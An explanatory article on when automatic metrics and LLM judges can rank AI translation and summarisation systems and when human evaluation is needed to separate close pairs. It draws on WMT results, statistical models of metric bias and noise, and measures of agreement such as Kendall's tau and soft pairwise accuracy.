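# Automatic metrics for coarse comparison of AI systems, human evaluation for close cases

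## Automatic metrics, human evaluation and the two-stage rule

Developers have two ways to compare AI systems that translate, summarise, converse or speak. An automatic metric is a program that scores a system's outputs. In human evaluation, people read or listen to a sample of the outputs and judge them. Most researchers treat human judgement as the standard and use metrics as a stand-in because metrics are much cheaper. Suppose a team has twenty translation systems, a metric that can score all their outputs in an hour, and money for 3,000 human judgements. If the team divides the judgements evenly, each system gets 150, and many go to systems that nobody was going to choose.

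The two-stage rule is a common way out. The team ranks all twenty systems with the metric and accepts that order wherever two systems lie far apart. It then spends the human judgements on the systems that the metric cannot separate: five leading candidates, say, with 600 judgements each. ("System" here means a model together with its prompts, decoding method and other settings, since a change to any of these can change the outputs.)

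Before relying on the rule, the team has to know how large a gap in metric scores must be to choose between two systems without human evaluation. It also has to know how larger gaps can mislead, since a metric may favour one kind of system by a wide margin for reasons that have little to do with quality. For smaller gaps, it needs to know whether 600 human judgements, or any number it can afford, will show which system is better.

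The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which has run yearly competitions since 2006, faces the same decision on a larger scale. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems and some 30 language pairs, with human evaluation for about half of the pairs. According to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), the organisers used automatic metrics to choose around twenty systems for each language pair. One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably below the best systems. Human evaluation corrected that mistake, but it could not have helped a good system that the metrics underrated, because the organisers would have dropped that system before anyone read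 its translations.

### Kinds of automatic metric

The oldest metrics still in wide use count overlapping words. BLEU, which dates from 2002, takes the runs of one, two, three and four words in a translation and computes what share of each length also occurs in one or more human reference translations. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies it by a penalty if the translation is shorter than the references. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), work through a sentence of 18 words and punctuation marks. In this sentence, 15 single words match, as do 10 of the 17 pairs, 5 of the 16 triples and 3 of the 15 runs of four. The shares are 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.20, and BLEU comes to about 0.42. The count is crude, because anyone can cut the sentence wherever two neighbouring words fail to match as a pair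 and shuffle the pieces without lowering the score. This gives at least 40,320 orderings, many of them nonsense.

A related metric, chrF, compares runs of characters instead of words, so the right word with the wrong ending still gets partial credit. ROUGE is the usual word-overlap metric for summaries.

Trained metrics are neural networks that have learned from past human ratings. COMET-22 converts the source text, the translation and the reference into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and predicts a quality score from them. Its training data include ratings from earlier WMT competitions. CometKiwi uses only the source and the translation, so it can score translations that have no reference. MetricX-25 uses a larger model, a 12-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to score translations.

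An LLM judge is a language model instructed to score or compare outputs. It does not need to be trained on ratings. For example, GEMBA-V2, an entry in the 2025 WMT metrics competition, is a prompt for the general-purpose model GPT-4.1 mini.

### Kinds of human protocol

The simplest protocol is direct rating. In the mid-2000s, judges typically gave each translation separate scores from 1 to 5 for fluency and adequacy (how much of the reference's meaning it kept). WMT later adopted direct assessment, in which annotators move a slider between 0 and 100. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) explains that the organisers then standardise each annotator's scores because people use the scale differently.

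In a pairwise preference test, people see two outputs for the same input and choose the better one. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two language models, is a prominent example. Systems there are compared against different opponents, so the operators need a statistical model to turn votes into a ranking. The ranking shows only how good the systems are relative to each other.

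In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), expert annotators mark every erroneous stretch of text and record its severity and category, such as punctuation or fluency. A minor error generally counts as minus 1 and a major one as minus 5, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error scores minus 7. Error Span Annotation (ESA) leaves out the categories. Annotators mark minor and major errors, then choose an overall score from 0 to 100. WMT's 2025 guidance described 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect". That year, WMT used MQM for two of the language pairs that people judged and ESA for the rest. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer variant that shows several translations of the same document on one screen, so that noticing an error in one helps the annotator find errors in the others.

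The human evaluation protocol determines what a metric has to predict. The true gap between two systems is the difference between the average human scores they would receive if people could judge unlimited items. A three-point gap on ESA's scale is not equivalent to a three-point gap on MQM's.

### Agreement on items and agreement on systems

An item is one test input and a system's output for it (translation researchers call this a "segment"). A metric can be inaccurate on individual items and still rank systems correctly, as these invented scores for two systems show.

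| Input | People: A | People: B | Metric: A | Metric: B | Same winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 75 | no |
| 2 | 90 | 60 | 85 | 55 | yes |
| 3 | 60 | 65 | 80 | 50 | no |
| 4 | 90 | 65 | 75 | 60 | yes |
| Average | 80 | 65 | 75 | 60 | yes |

On single inputs, the metric picks the translation that people prefer two times out of four, which is no better than chance. But the average metric scores and average human scores put the systems in the same order, with the same difference between them. This is because the metric underestimates A's advantage on inputs 1 and 4 and overestimates it on input 3, and these errors cancel.

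Researchers therefore report two kinds of agreement between metrics and people. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, set out the calculations for summaries. For system-level agreement, researchers average each system's metric scores and human scores over all inputs, then correlate the two sets of averages. For item-level agreement, they correlate the metric and human scores across systems on each input separately, then average those correlations.

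The order of averaging and correlating affects which metric looks best. In the 2025 WMT competition, LLM judges led at the system level, but Lavie and colleagues found them behind chrF and two other simple reference-based metrics at the item level, which surprised the organisers. The 2026 edition kept separate measures for the two levels, according to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models. Averaging can hide many item-level changes. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a metric whose final checking pass altered 2,726 of 26,885 item scores, about one in ten, but left the ranking of systems almost unchanged.

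A correlation coefficient runs from minus 1 to 1. At 1 the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and at 0 they have no linear relation. When the eight outputs in the table are pooled, the metric's scores correlate with the human ones at 0.49, which means they share about a quarter of their variation (0.49 squared). When researchers write that a metric agrees "moderately" with people, they usually mean an item-level correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) uses "moderate" for that range and "very weak" for 0.2 or less, but elsewhere lists a correlation of 0.47 as weak. Because the labels are loose, it is safer to ask for the number and whether it was calculated over items or systems. In WMT's 2019 competition, the metrics that used references generally correlated with human scores above 0.8 at the system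 level, but a metric with that record may still correlate only moderately at the item level.

### Standard error, confidence intervals and significance

An average over a sample varies from one sample to another. The standard error measures how much, and is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of their number. If human scores on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 and each of two systems gets 150 judgements, the standard error of each average is 25/√150, or about 2.04 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2.04² + 2.04²), or about 2.9 points.

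A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value about 95 times in 100. If a team splits 3,000 judgements evenly over twenty systems and finds the first system 4 points ahead of the second, the interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to 9.7. It includes zero, so the second system may be the better one. The second stage uses the same number of judgements on fewer systems. With 600 judgements each, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.4 and the interval runs from 1.2 to 6.8, which excludes zero, so the team can detect a difference that the even split would have left in doubt.

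A significance test calculates how often a difference at least this large would occur if the two systems were equally good. By convention, evaluators call the result significant when that probability is below 5%. For the 4-point lead, it is about 17% with 150 judgements each and under 1% with 600. A result that isn't significant shows only that the sample was too small to tell the systems apart, not that they are equal. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, use the same quantities to estimate the chance that the observed order is right as Φ(difference / standard error), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the 4-point lead, this chance is 92% with 150 judgements each and 99.7% with 600.

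These calculations treat the two samples as independent. When people judge both systems on the same inputs, a hard input tends to lower both scores, so a paired test, which uses the difference between the two scores on each input, usually needs fewer judgements. BLEU is not an average of item scores, so evaluators use the bootstrap. They draw many new test sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and count how often the same system still scores higher.

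Two systems form a close pair when their true gap is small compared with the error of the method that compares them, so the 4-point pair is close at 150 judgements and much less so at 600. Scoring more items shrinks a metric's standard error in the same way and takes very little effort, and with enough items a difference of a fraction of a point becomes significant. But that significance applies only to the metric's own average. Metric bias is the part of a metric's error on a pair of systems that remains however many items it scores. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned participants of one likely source of this bias, which is that a ranking by automatic metrics may overrate systems that generate several candidate translations and use an automatic score to pick one.

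### Where the rule comes from

Researchers began warning about BLEU soon after it was introduced. In a 2005 test of Arabic-to-English translation by NIST, the American standards institute, people ranked one of the seven entries first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers who knew no Arabic had helped to produce that entry by choosing among machine translations of phrases and editing the result, so its wording differed from that of the other six, which were fully automatic. Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated that BLEU scores accounted for 87% of the variation in human adequacy scores among the six automatic entries, but only 14% when the seventh was included. They also had three judges rate 300 sentences from each of three French-to-English systems. BLEU greatly underrated Systran, which used hand-written rules, compared with systems that had learned phrases statistically.

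Their advice differed from the two-stage rule. They thought BLEU was suitable for tracking changes within one system and for comparing systems of similar design, but not for comparing very different designs. On this view, a metric is safe to use when the systems work in similar ways. A wide gap in quality is not enough, since BLEU ranked the edited entry near the bottom even though it was clearly the best of the seven.

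The idea that metrics can handle large gaps but fail on small ones developed later. Novikova and colleagues found in 2017 that word-overlap metrics could identify bad sentences but could not distinguish good ones from middling ones. The best summary of the rule is in the introduction to the paper by Mathur and colleagues, who took WMT's 2019 results to suggest that metrics were reliable only for "coarse distinctions between poor and good translation outputs". In their conclusion, they went further, judging all automatic metrics inadequate substitutes for human evaluation and asking researchers to back small metric gains with manual evaluation. The two-stage rule relies on metrics somewhat more than that conclusion supports. These findings predate LLM judges, and the systems of 2005 and 2019 are long out of use, as are some of the metrics.

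WMT has since moved away from the first stage. For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) announced that it would not use automatic scores to drop weak systems or publish a preliminary automatic ranking. People would judge every main submission except obviously broken ones, although the organisers could remove the worst systems in the unrestricted track if too many arrived. Instead of a metric cut-off, they planned to use dynamic sampling, in which early human judgements are used to identify weaker systems and fewer further judgements are collected for them. The call for another of the conference's tasks describes this as sampling weaker systems "less and less" as the evaluation goes on (WMT, 2026).

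## Why a metric with moderate agreement can rank systems that are far apart

The first stage of the rule can work because many of a metric's errors on single outputs cancel in the average. Von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, analyse a simple kind of metric that labels each output adequate or inadequate. Suppose that such a metric correctly labels about 70% of adequate outputs and 70% of inadequate ones, and that system A produces adequate outputs 60% of the time and system B 50% of the time. The metric passes 70% of A's adequate outputs and 30% of its inadequate ones, or 54% of its outputs overall (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). For B the figure is 50%. The metric's errors shrink the gap from 10 points to 4, but A is still ahead, and with enough outputs a 4-point lead can be distinguished from chance variation. Von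 Däniken and colleagues calculate that 1,000 automatic ratings from a metric of this accuracy can separate systems about 11 points apart, and that 50,000 can separate systems 1.5 points apart.

Suppose that B's bad outputs are unusually fluent, and the metric passes 40% of them instead of 30%. B's pass rate rises to 55% (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4), which puts it ahead of A. The metric is only slightly less accurate on single outputs, but its errors now favour B, and averaging does not remove that bias. An evaluator who knew the metric's error rates for each system could correct for them, but estimating those rates requires human judgements of each system's outputs.

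### A model of bias and noise

For any two systems, let g be the true gap and D the metric difference, both in points on the human scale. Then

D = g + B + noise

B is the metric bias for that pair, and the noise is the sampling error from scoring a limited number of items. Bias differs from pair to pair, and the model assumes that it follows a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation s_B. Once the metric has scored enough items for the noise to be negligible, it gets a pair wrong only if the bias runs against the better system and exceeds the gap. The chance of a correct order is therefore

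Φ(g / s_B)

People, in this model, have noise and no bias. If the human score difference between the two systems on one item has standard deviation s_H, the average over L items has a standard error of s_H/√L, and the chance of a correct order is

Φ(g × √L / s_H)

Suppose s_B is 2 points and s_H is 20. With unlimited items, the metric correctly orders a pair with a 5-point gap 99.4% of the time and a pair with a 1-point gap 69% of the time. Human judgments of 100 items are equally accurate, since 20/√100 is also 2. People would have to judge about 1,080 items to reach 95% on the 1-point gap, which the metric cannot reach with any number of items.

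The table adds the metric's noise back in, assuming that its score differences vary as much from item to item as the human ones do. The bias is then the only difference between the two methods.

| Items scored | Metric, 5-point gap | People, 5-point gap | Metric, 1-point gap | People, 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.1% | 99.4% | 63.8% | 69.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | over 99.9% | 68.3% | 94.3% |
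| 10,000 | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 69.1% | over 99.9% |

More human labels keep reducing the error, but more metric scores soon stop helping. Increasing the number of metric scores from 1,000 to 10,000 gains less than one percentage point on the close pair.

The two formulas also show that the break-even point does not depend on the gap between the systems. The metric is as accurate as a human evaluation of (s_H/s_B)² items, here 100, whether the systems are 1 point apart or 5. In this model, then, human evaluation has no special advantage for close pairs. The gap matters because either method can rank systems that are far apart, and the metric is cheaper. A close pair requires a more accurate method than the metric, and human evaluation is more accurate only if it covers more items than the break-even number.

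### Bias in recent metrics

Scoring more items with a metric does not remove the metric's bias. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, drew repeated samples from six WMT datasets of 2022–2024. In the Czech–Ukrainian data, they compared a significance test on 880 items scored by MetricX with a test on 80 items judged by people. With eleven times the data, an unbiased metric should have detected the better system more often at every size of gap, but MetricX detected it less often for some pairs. They also built 95% confidence intervals from the scores of GEMBA, an LLM judge. The intervals were very narrow, and only about 30% contained the true difference. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about LLM judges in general, that further comparisons narrow the interval around a biased estimate without correcting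 it.

Chat assistants provide a test in which some judges have little bias and others a lot. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons on which users had already voted. All five agreed poorly with the users on single comparisons, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Claude Haiku 4.5 (kappa 0.27) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.30) still ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did, with 2 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, had a kappa of 0.05 and got 15 pairs wrong.

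Han and Kim then took the 23 pairs on which voters had a clear preference and measured how many judgements it took to recover that preference in at least 95% of random samples. On eight pairs, it took 50 or more human votes. With Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs, so their verdicts were less noisy than individual votes. The other three judges often failed even with the largest samples, of up to 100 verdicts: Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 6 pairs, Claude Opus 5.5 on 8 and Luna on 16. On these pairs, the judge either had the opposite preference to the voters, which more verdicts would not correct, or had a preference too slight to show in samples of that size. However, the voters are only one standard, and a judge that disagrees with them may be applying stricter criteria.

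Overall agreement also doesn't show which pairs a metric gets wrong. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that each agreed with humans on exactly 60% of comparisons. The judges differed only in whether their errors were spread evenly across pairs or fell mostly on pairs that were far apart in quality. The rankings became much less accurate as errors shifted to the far-apart pairs. Errors on close pairs matter less because swapping two neighbours barely changes a ranking.

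They found something similar with real judges and 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability. When the order of the two texts was swapped, a small model, Gemma-3-4B, gave the same verdict for only 22% of pairs, while GPT-5.4-nano did so for 78%. Gemma was more consistent on the quarter of pairs furthest apart (46%) than on the closest quarter (9%). Yet the two models' rankings correlated with the teachers' ranking almost equally well, at 0.68 and 0.69. These are rankings of single texts, each compared with many others, so they support the general argument more than any specific figure for systems.

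### How many human judgements a metric is worth

*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) makes the most direct comparison of metric bias with human noise. The translation data came from WMT 2016 to 2019 and covered 261 systems translating into English, with 1,324 pairs of systems that had competed in the same year and language pair. Crowd workers and researchers had rated the translations from 0 to 100, with about 1,300 to 5,600 judgements per system. The summarization data came from SummEval, in which three experts rated 100 outputs from each of 17 systems for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

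Their measure was pairwise error, the share of system pairs that a metric orders differently from the human evaluation. Part of this error is not the metric's fault, because the human evaluation also names the wrong system now and then. To separate the causes, they used a decomposition that Pedro Domingos had published in 2000. For each pair,

expected disagreement = c₀ × noise + bias + c₁ × variance

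Noise is the probability that the human evaluation puts the systems in the wrong order because it has a limited number of judgements. Bias is 1 if the metric would get the order wrong even with unlimited outputs, and 0 otherwise. Variance is the probability that the metric's order on a real test set differs from its order on unlimited outputs.

The two multipliers account for errors that offset each other. c₁ is +1 when the metric's long-run order is right, because a chance reversal then creates an error, and −1 when that order is wrong, because a reversal then corrects one. c₀ is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the metric ranks the truly better system higher. If the metric is no better than chance, p is one half and c₀ is zero, since the metric will disagree with the human result half the time whether or not that result is correct. Averaged over many pairs, bias is the share of pairs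 that the metric would still get wrong after scoring unlimited outputs. In the model above, those are the pairs for which B has the opposite sign to the true gap and is larger in size.

Wei and Jia estimated each part with 10,000 bootstrap samples. The table shows some of their results as percentages of pairs. BERTScore compares the embeddings of words in the output with those in the reference, and TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference.

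| Task and method | Observed error | Bias part | Variance part | Human-noise part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: BERTScore | 10.2 | 8.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Translation: chrF | 12.4 | 10.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Translation: BLEU | 14.1 | 12.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Translation: TER | 18.4 | 17.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Translation: repeat of the human evaluation | 6.5 | 0 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Summaries: ROUGE-4 | 29.6 | 29.4 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
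| Summaries: BERTScore | 33.0 | 33.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Nearly all of each metric's error is bias, so larger test sets would have reduced it by at most a point or two. The analysis treats the average of unlimited human judgements as the truth, so all of the human error is noise by assumption.

They then asked how few human judgements would produce as many errors as each metric's bias. For BERTScore on translation, it was about 600 per system. On average over these pairs, a human evaluation with fewer judgements would have ordered systems less accurately than BERTScore did. Crowd ratings in 2019 had a standard deviation of about 29 points, so with 600 judgements per system, the difference between two systems' average ratings has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points. If the model above holds, BERTScore's s_B on these pairs was also about 1.7 points.

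Careless or inconsistent annotators explain only part of this. Wei and Jia also calculated results for a "perfect annotator", who gives every translation the average score it would get from unlimited crowd workers. In the 2019 data, the standard deviation was 21.4 points for annotator noise and 19.3 for translation quality. A perfect annotator removes the annotator noise, but any sample of translations may be better or worse than the system's usual output. BERTScore was still worth about 300 of this annotator's judgements.

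Item-level correlations can make a metric look poor partly because the human scores are noisy. By the same figures, even a metric that exactly reproduced the perfect annotator's scores would correlate with single crowd judgements at only about 0.67 (19.3/28.8).

For summaries, by contrast, no metric came close to the experts at any number of judgements. The experts' scores were less noisy than crowd ratings, and the metrics' bias was much larger, with even the best metric wrong on more than a quarter of pairs. Researchers therefore have to test for each task whether a metric is better than a small human sample.

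### The challenge to the second stage

The two-stage rule assumes that people judge close pairs better than metrics do. But Wei and Jia say a translation metric can do better than people when there are few human judgements or when the systems are similar in quality. Their power calculation shows that reliably detecting a 1-point gap takes at least 10,000 judgements, even from a perfect annotator. The top five Chinese–English systems at WMT 2019 were within 3 points of each other.

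If the team with twenty systems splits its judgements evenly, each system gets 150, far below BERTScore's break-even point. The two-stage rule gives each finalist 600, which is only about the break-even point, so the human stage would be roughly as accurate as the metric that chose the finalists. The human stage would still be useful, because the two methods make different errors and the team can combine them, but the team should not automatically trust the human order where they conflict. With 100 judgements per finalist, the team would do better to trust the metric. The break-even number comes from old systems and crowd ratings, so a team today would have to estimate its own.

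The second claim has weaker support. Wei and Jia note that BERTScore differences were significant on more than half of the pairs for which human evaluation showed no significant difference. But a biased metric can give a significant result in the wrong direction, as GEMBA's narrow intervals illustrate. The figure of 600 is also an average over close and distant pairs, and it would hold for close pairs only if bias were about as large there as elsewhere.

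Wei and Jia begin with a case from WMT 2020 in which human evaluation ranked two systems in the opposite order from most metrics, and a second human evaluation agreed with the metrics. They suggest that sampling variance may explain the first result. But *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports that professional translators carried out the second evaluation, so the original annotators may instead have had a bias that a larger sample would not have removed.

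### What the model assumes

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in WMT 2020 entries, using the MQM protocol and with the whole document in view. The professionals ranked one human translation from Chinese second of ten entries, behind another human translation, while WMT's crowd workers had ranked it last of the nine they rated. Most automatic metrics agreed with the professionals' ranking better than WMT's own human scores did.

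If professional ratings are the standard, crowd ratings are also biased, and their accuracy in ranking systems levels off, just as the metric's does. If the crowd's bias has a standard deviation of 1 point, crowd ratings would correctly order two systems 1 point apart at most 84% of the time, however many judgements were collected. A metric as accurate as 600 crowd judgements might then be as accurate as any number of them. Wei and Jia acknowledge that the standard can change. For example, WMT rankings have changed when annotators rated grammar instead of meaning.

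*Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) compares newer metrics with better annotators than earlier work did. It takes one group of MQM annotators as the standard and scores both the metrics and other human evaluators against it. The score is soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how well each evaluator or metric orders systems and takes account of statistical confidence. On the 2024 English–Spanish test, the metric CometKiwi-XXL scored 86% and annotators using the ESA protocol scored 80%. On the 2023 Chinese–English test, two further MQM groups scored about 95% and the best metric 93%, a difference that was not significant. Proietti and colleagues decline to call this human parity, partly because a metric may score well by matching the habits of the MQM raters. For the same reason, human evaluators who used a different protocol were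 at a disadvantage.

The formula for the metric assumes that the metric's bias is centred on zero, so that it helps the better system as often as it hurts it. *Favi-Score* (2024) criticises Wei and Jia's analysis for showing how biased a metric is but not the direction of the bias or which systems benefit. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, measured both for XCOMET, a trained metric, on 15 Chinese–English systems from WMT 2023. They fitted one rising curve to all systems together to convert XCOMET scores to MQM points, then compared each system's average converted score with its average human score.

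XCOMET's converted score was 0.8 points too low for the best system, Lan-BridgeMT, and 2.0 points too high for the worst, NLLB-Greedy. This combined bias of 2.8 points shrank the gap between them from 4.5 points in the human ratings to 1.7, but did not change their order. Lan-BridgeMT led the runner-up, GPT4-5shot, by only 0.2 points in the human ratings, so a bias of 0.3 points was enough to reverse their order.

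The metric overrated each of the bottom three systems by about 1.5 points or more, so the bias in this dataset tended to shrink large gaps. In the invented example, a bias that took 1 point off every gap on average would leave the metric ordering the 1-point pair correctly only 50% of the time, but it would still order the 5-point pair correctly 97.7% of the time. Bias is a more serious problem with systems tuned to the metric, because it can be large and always favours them.

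These results also suggest that s_B depends on which systems are compared. Calculated from von Däniken and colleagues' figures, the typical difference in bias between two systems is about 1.1 points across all 15 systems, but about 0.2 among the nine that people ranked third to eleventh. This favours Wei and Jia's second claim, since a metric may be less biased on systems of similar quality than its overall record would suggest. But this is one metric on one language pair, and it reversed the order of the top two systems.

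The model adds the gap and the bias as if both were in human points, but metrics have their own units. Converting metric points to human points cannot change the order of two averages if one metric point always equals the same number of human points, but it can if the conversion is curved. Suppose that a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 on the metric corresponds to a loss of 2 human points, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 corresponds to a loss of 6. A system that scores 0.8 on every item then has the same metric average as one that scores 0.9 on half the items and 0.7 on the rest, but its human average is 2 points higher.

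The conversion may also differ between systems. In the XCOMET data, a score of 0.7 corresponded to a human score of −5.2 for a Lan-BridgeMT translation and −10.2 for an NLLB-Greedy one. No single curve fits both, and the mismatch is part of B in the model. To use Φ(g/s_B) on new systems, a team therefore has to estimate the conversion and s_B from systems that people have already judged. These estimates are reliable only to the extent that the new systems are similar to the ones already judged.

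## How agreement with people changes as systems get closer

If a metric's bias has the same typical size for every pair of systems, the metric should rank two systems well when they differ greatly in quality and badly when they are close. Researchers have tested this by measuring how well metrics agree with people across all systems, then only among systems of similar quality. Agreement is usually lower among the similar systems. The size of the drop depends partly on how agreement is measured, and errors in the human scores cause some of it.

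### Four measures of agreement

Suppose that five systems have these average scores, all invented.

| System | People | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 83 |
| B | 79 | 85 |
| C | 78 | 82 |
| D | 77 | 84 |
| E | 50 | 60 |

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. If h and m are a system's human and metric averages, and h̄ and m̄ are the means over all systems, then

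r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

Kendall's τ ignores the size of the differences and counts pairs. Let P be the number of pairs that the metric and people put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. T counts the pairs that tie only on the metric, and U those that tie only in the human scores. The usual version is

τ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T) × (P + Q + U))

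The five systems make ten pairs. Seven have the same order and three the opposite, so τ is 0.4.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric and people rank in the same order, here 70%. Without ties, it equals (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *To Ship or Not to Ship* because some metrics' score ranges differ between languages. A correlation over pairs from many languages would mix those ranges, but the order within each pair does not depend on them.

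Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) also considers how certain each order is. For each pair, it uses a one-sided p-value, the probability that the first system would lead by at least this much if the two were equally good. The p-value is near 0 when the first system is clearly ahead, 0.5 when the two are level and near 1 when it is clearly behind. SPA is the average over all pairs of

1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|

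Suppose every difference in the example has a standard error of 2 points. People rate A 1 point above B, which gives a p-value of 0.31. The metric scores A 2 points below B, which gives a p-value of 0.84. The pair therefore gets 0.47 credit, whereas pairwise accuracy would give it 0.

| Measure | All five systems | Without E |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.40 | 0.00 |
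| Pairwise accuracy | 70% | 50% |
| SPA | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The metric's ranking of the four best systems is unrelated to the human ranking. Pearson's r barely reflects this, because one very bad system is enough to bring it close to 1.

Two systems rarely have exactly the same average score, but the difference between their human scores is often not statistically significant. Pairwise accuracy still counts a metric as right or wrong on such a pair by whether it matches the human ranking, which may be due to chance. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) gives the metric nearly full credit if the p-values for the human and metric differences are both close to 0.5, meaning that neither difference is clear.

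All four measures are unstable when few systems are compared. Four systems form only six pairs, so a single reversal changes pairwise accuracy by 17 percentage points. Pearson's r is even less reliable. If human and metric scores are unrelated and normally distributed, r over four systems is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and it exceeds 0.8 one time in ten.

### Outliers and leading systems in translation

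WMT judged metrics by their Pearson correlation with human scores from 2014 and switched to pairwise accuracy in 2021. In 2019, the organisers of its metrics competition ranked the translation systems by human score and recalculated the correlation for smaller and smaller groups of the best systems. In 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the group shrank, and it was close to zero or negative for the best four systems.

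Mathur and colleagues used the same data to test one explanation, that metrics fail on very good translations. In four language pairs, the best systems were close to human quality, so r should have fallen sharply in all four. It did for German–English and English–German, but it stayed level for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. It also fell for English–Kazakh, where the best systems were far below human quality.

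They then kept the number of systems constant by taking windows of four or eight neighbouring systems, from the worst to the best, and found no consistent trend with quality. With four systems, the results were erratic. For German–English, BLEU and chrF correlated perfectly with people on the systems ranked second to fifth, but r dropped to −1 on those ranked first to fourth. These windows share three systems, so the correlation could swing this far only if those three were very close together and the remaining system in each window decided the result.

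Mathur and colleagues conclude that metrics can look equally bad on any small group of similar systems, whether the systems are good or poor, and that this is partly due to chance. They do not think the 10 to 15 systems in a typical language pair are enough to tell whether metrics become less reliable as quality rises.

They had firmer evidence on outliers. To identify outliers, they measured how far each system's human score was from the median, divided that distance by 1.483 times the median of all the distances, and removed systems with a result above 2.5. In the invented example, system E's result is 18.9. The table shows some of their results. YiSi-1 compares the meaning of a translation with that of the reference, while YiSi-2 compares it with that of the source text.

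| Language pair and metric | r, all systems | r, without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| English–German: BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German: YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English–German: YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh: BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English–Finnish: BLEU | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gujarati–English: BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2's entire correlation with human scores for English–German came from one very poor system, which it correctly scored low. Its scores for the other 20 systems were unrelated to the human scores. BLEU looked nearly as good as YiSi-1 until the outliers were removed. In Gujarati–English, most metrics scored the outlier too high, so removing it raised their correlations. Mathur and colleagues therefore warn against reporting only the correlation without outliers, because misjudging a very bad system is a serious error.

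These results fit the first stage of the two-stage rule fairly well, since metrics usually ranked a system below the others when it was far worse. But a high correlation across systems of widely varying quality is very little evidence that a metric ranks the best ones correctly.

### Close pairs in summarisation

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, selected close pairs of systems by the difference in their metric scores. This is closer to practice, because a team deciding whether to pay for human evaluation knows the difference in metric scores but not in human scores.

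The analysis covered 16 systems from SummEval and 25 from REALSumm, both collections of human judgements on news summaries. Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, had a τ of 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm. For pairs less than 0.5 ROUGE points apart, τ was only 0.08 on SummEval and 0.0 on REALSumm. Recent papers had reported an average improvement of 0.5 points over earlier systems on the same news dataset.

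BERTScore's τ on SummEval fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth. Ignoring ties, its pairwise accuracy fell from about 88% to 71%, so it was still useful for comparing close pairs. ROUGE-1's accuracy on the closest fifth was 54%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

These figures come from few pairs. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, and only about 24 of them lie within half a ROUGE point. A τ of 0.08 means that roughly 13 of those pairs are in the right order and 11 are in the wrong order. Reversing one pair would change τ to 0 or 0.17.

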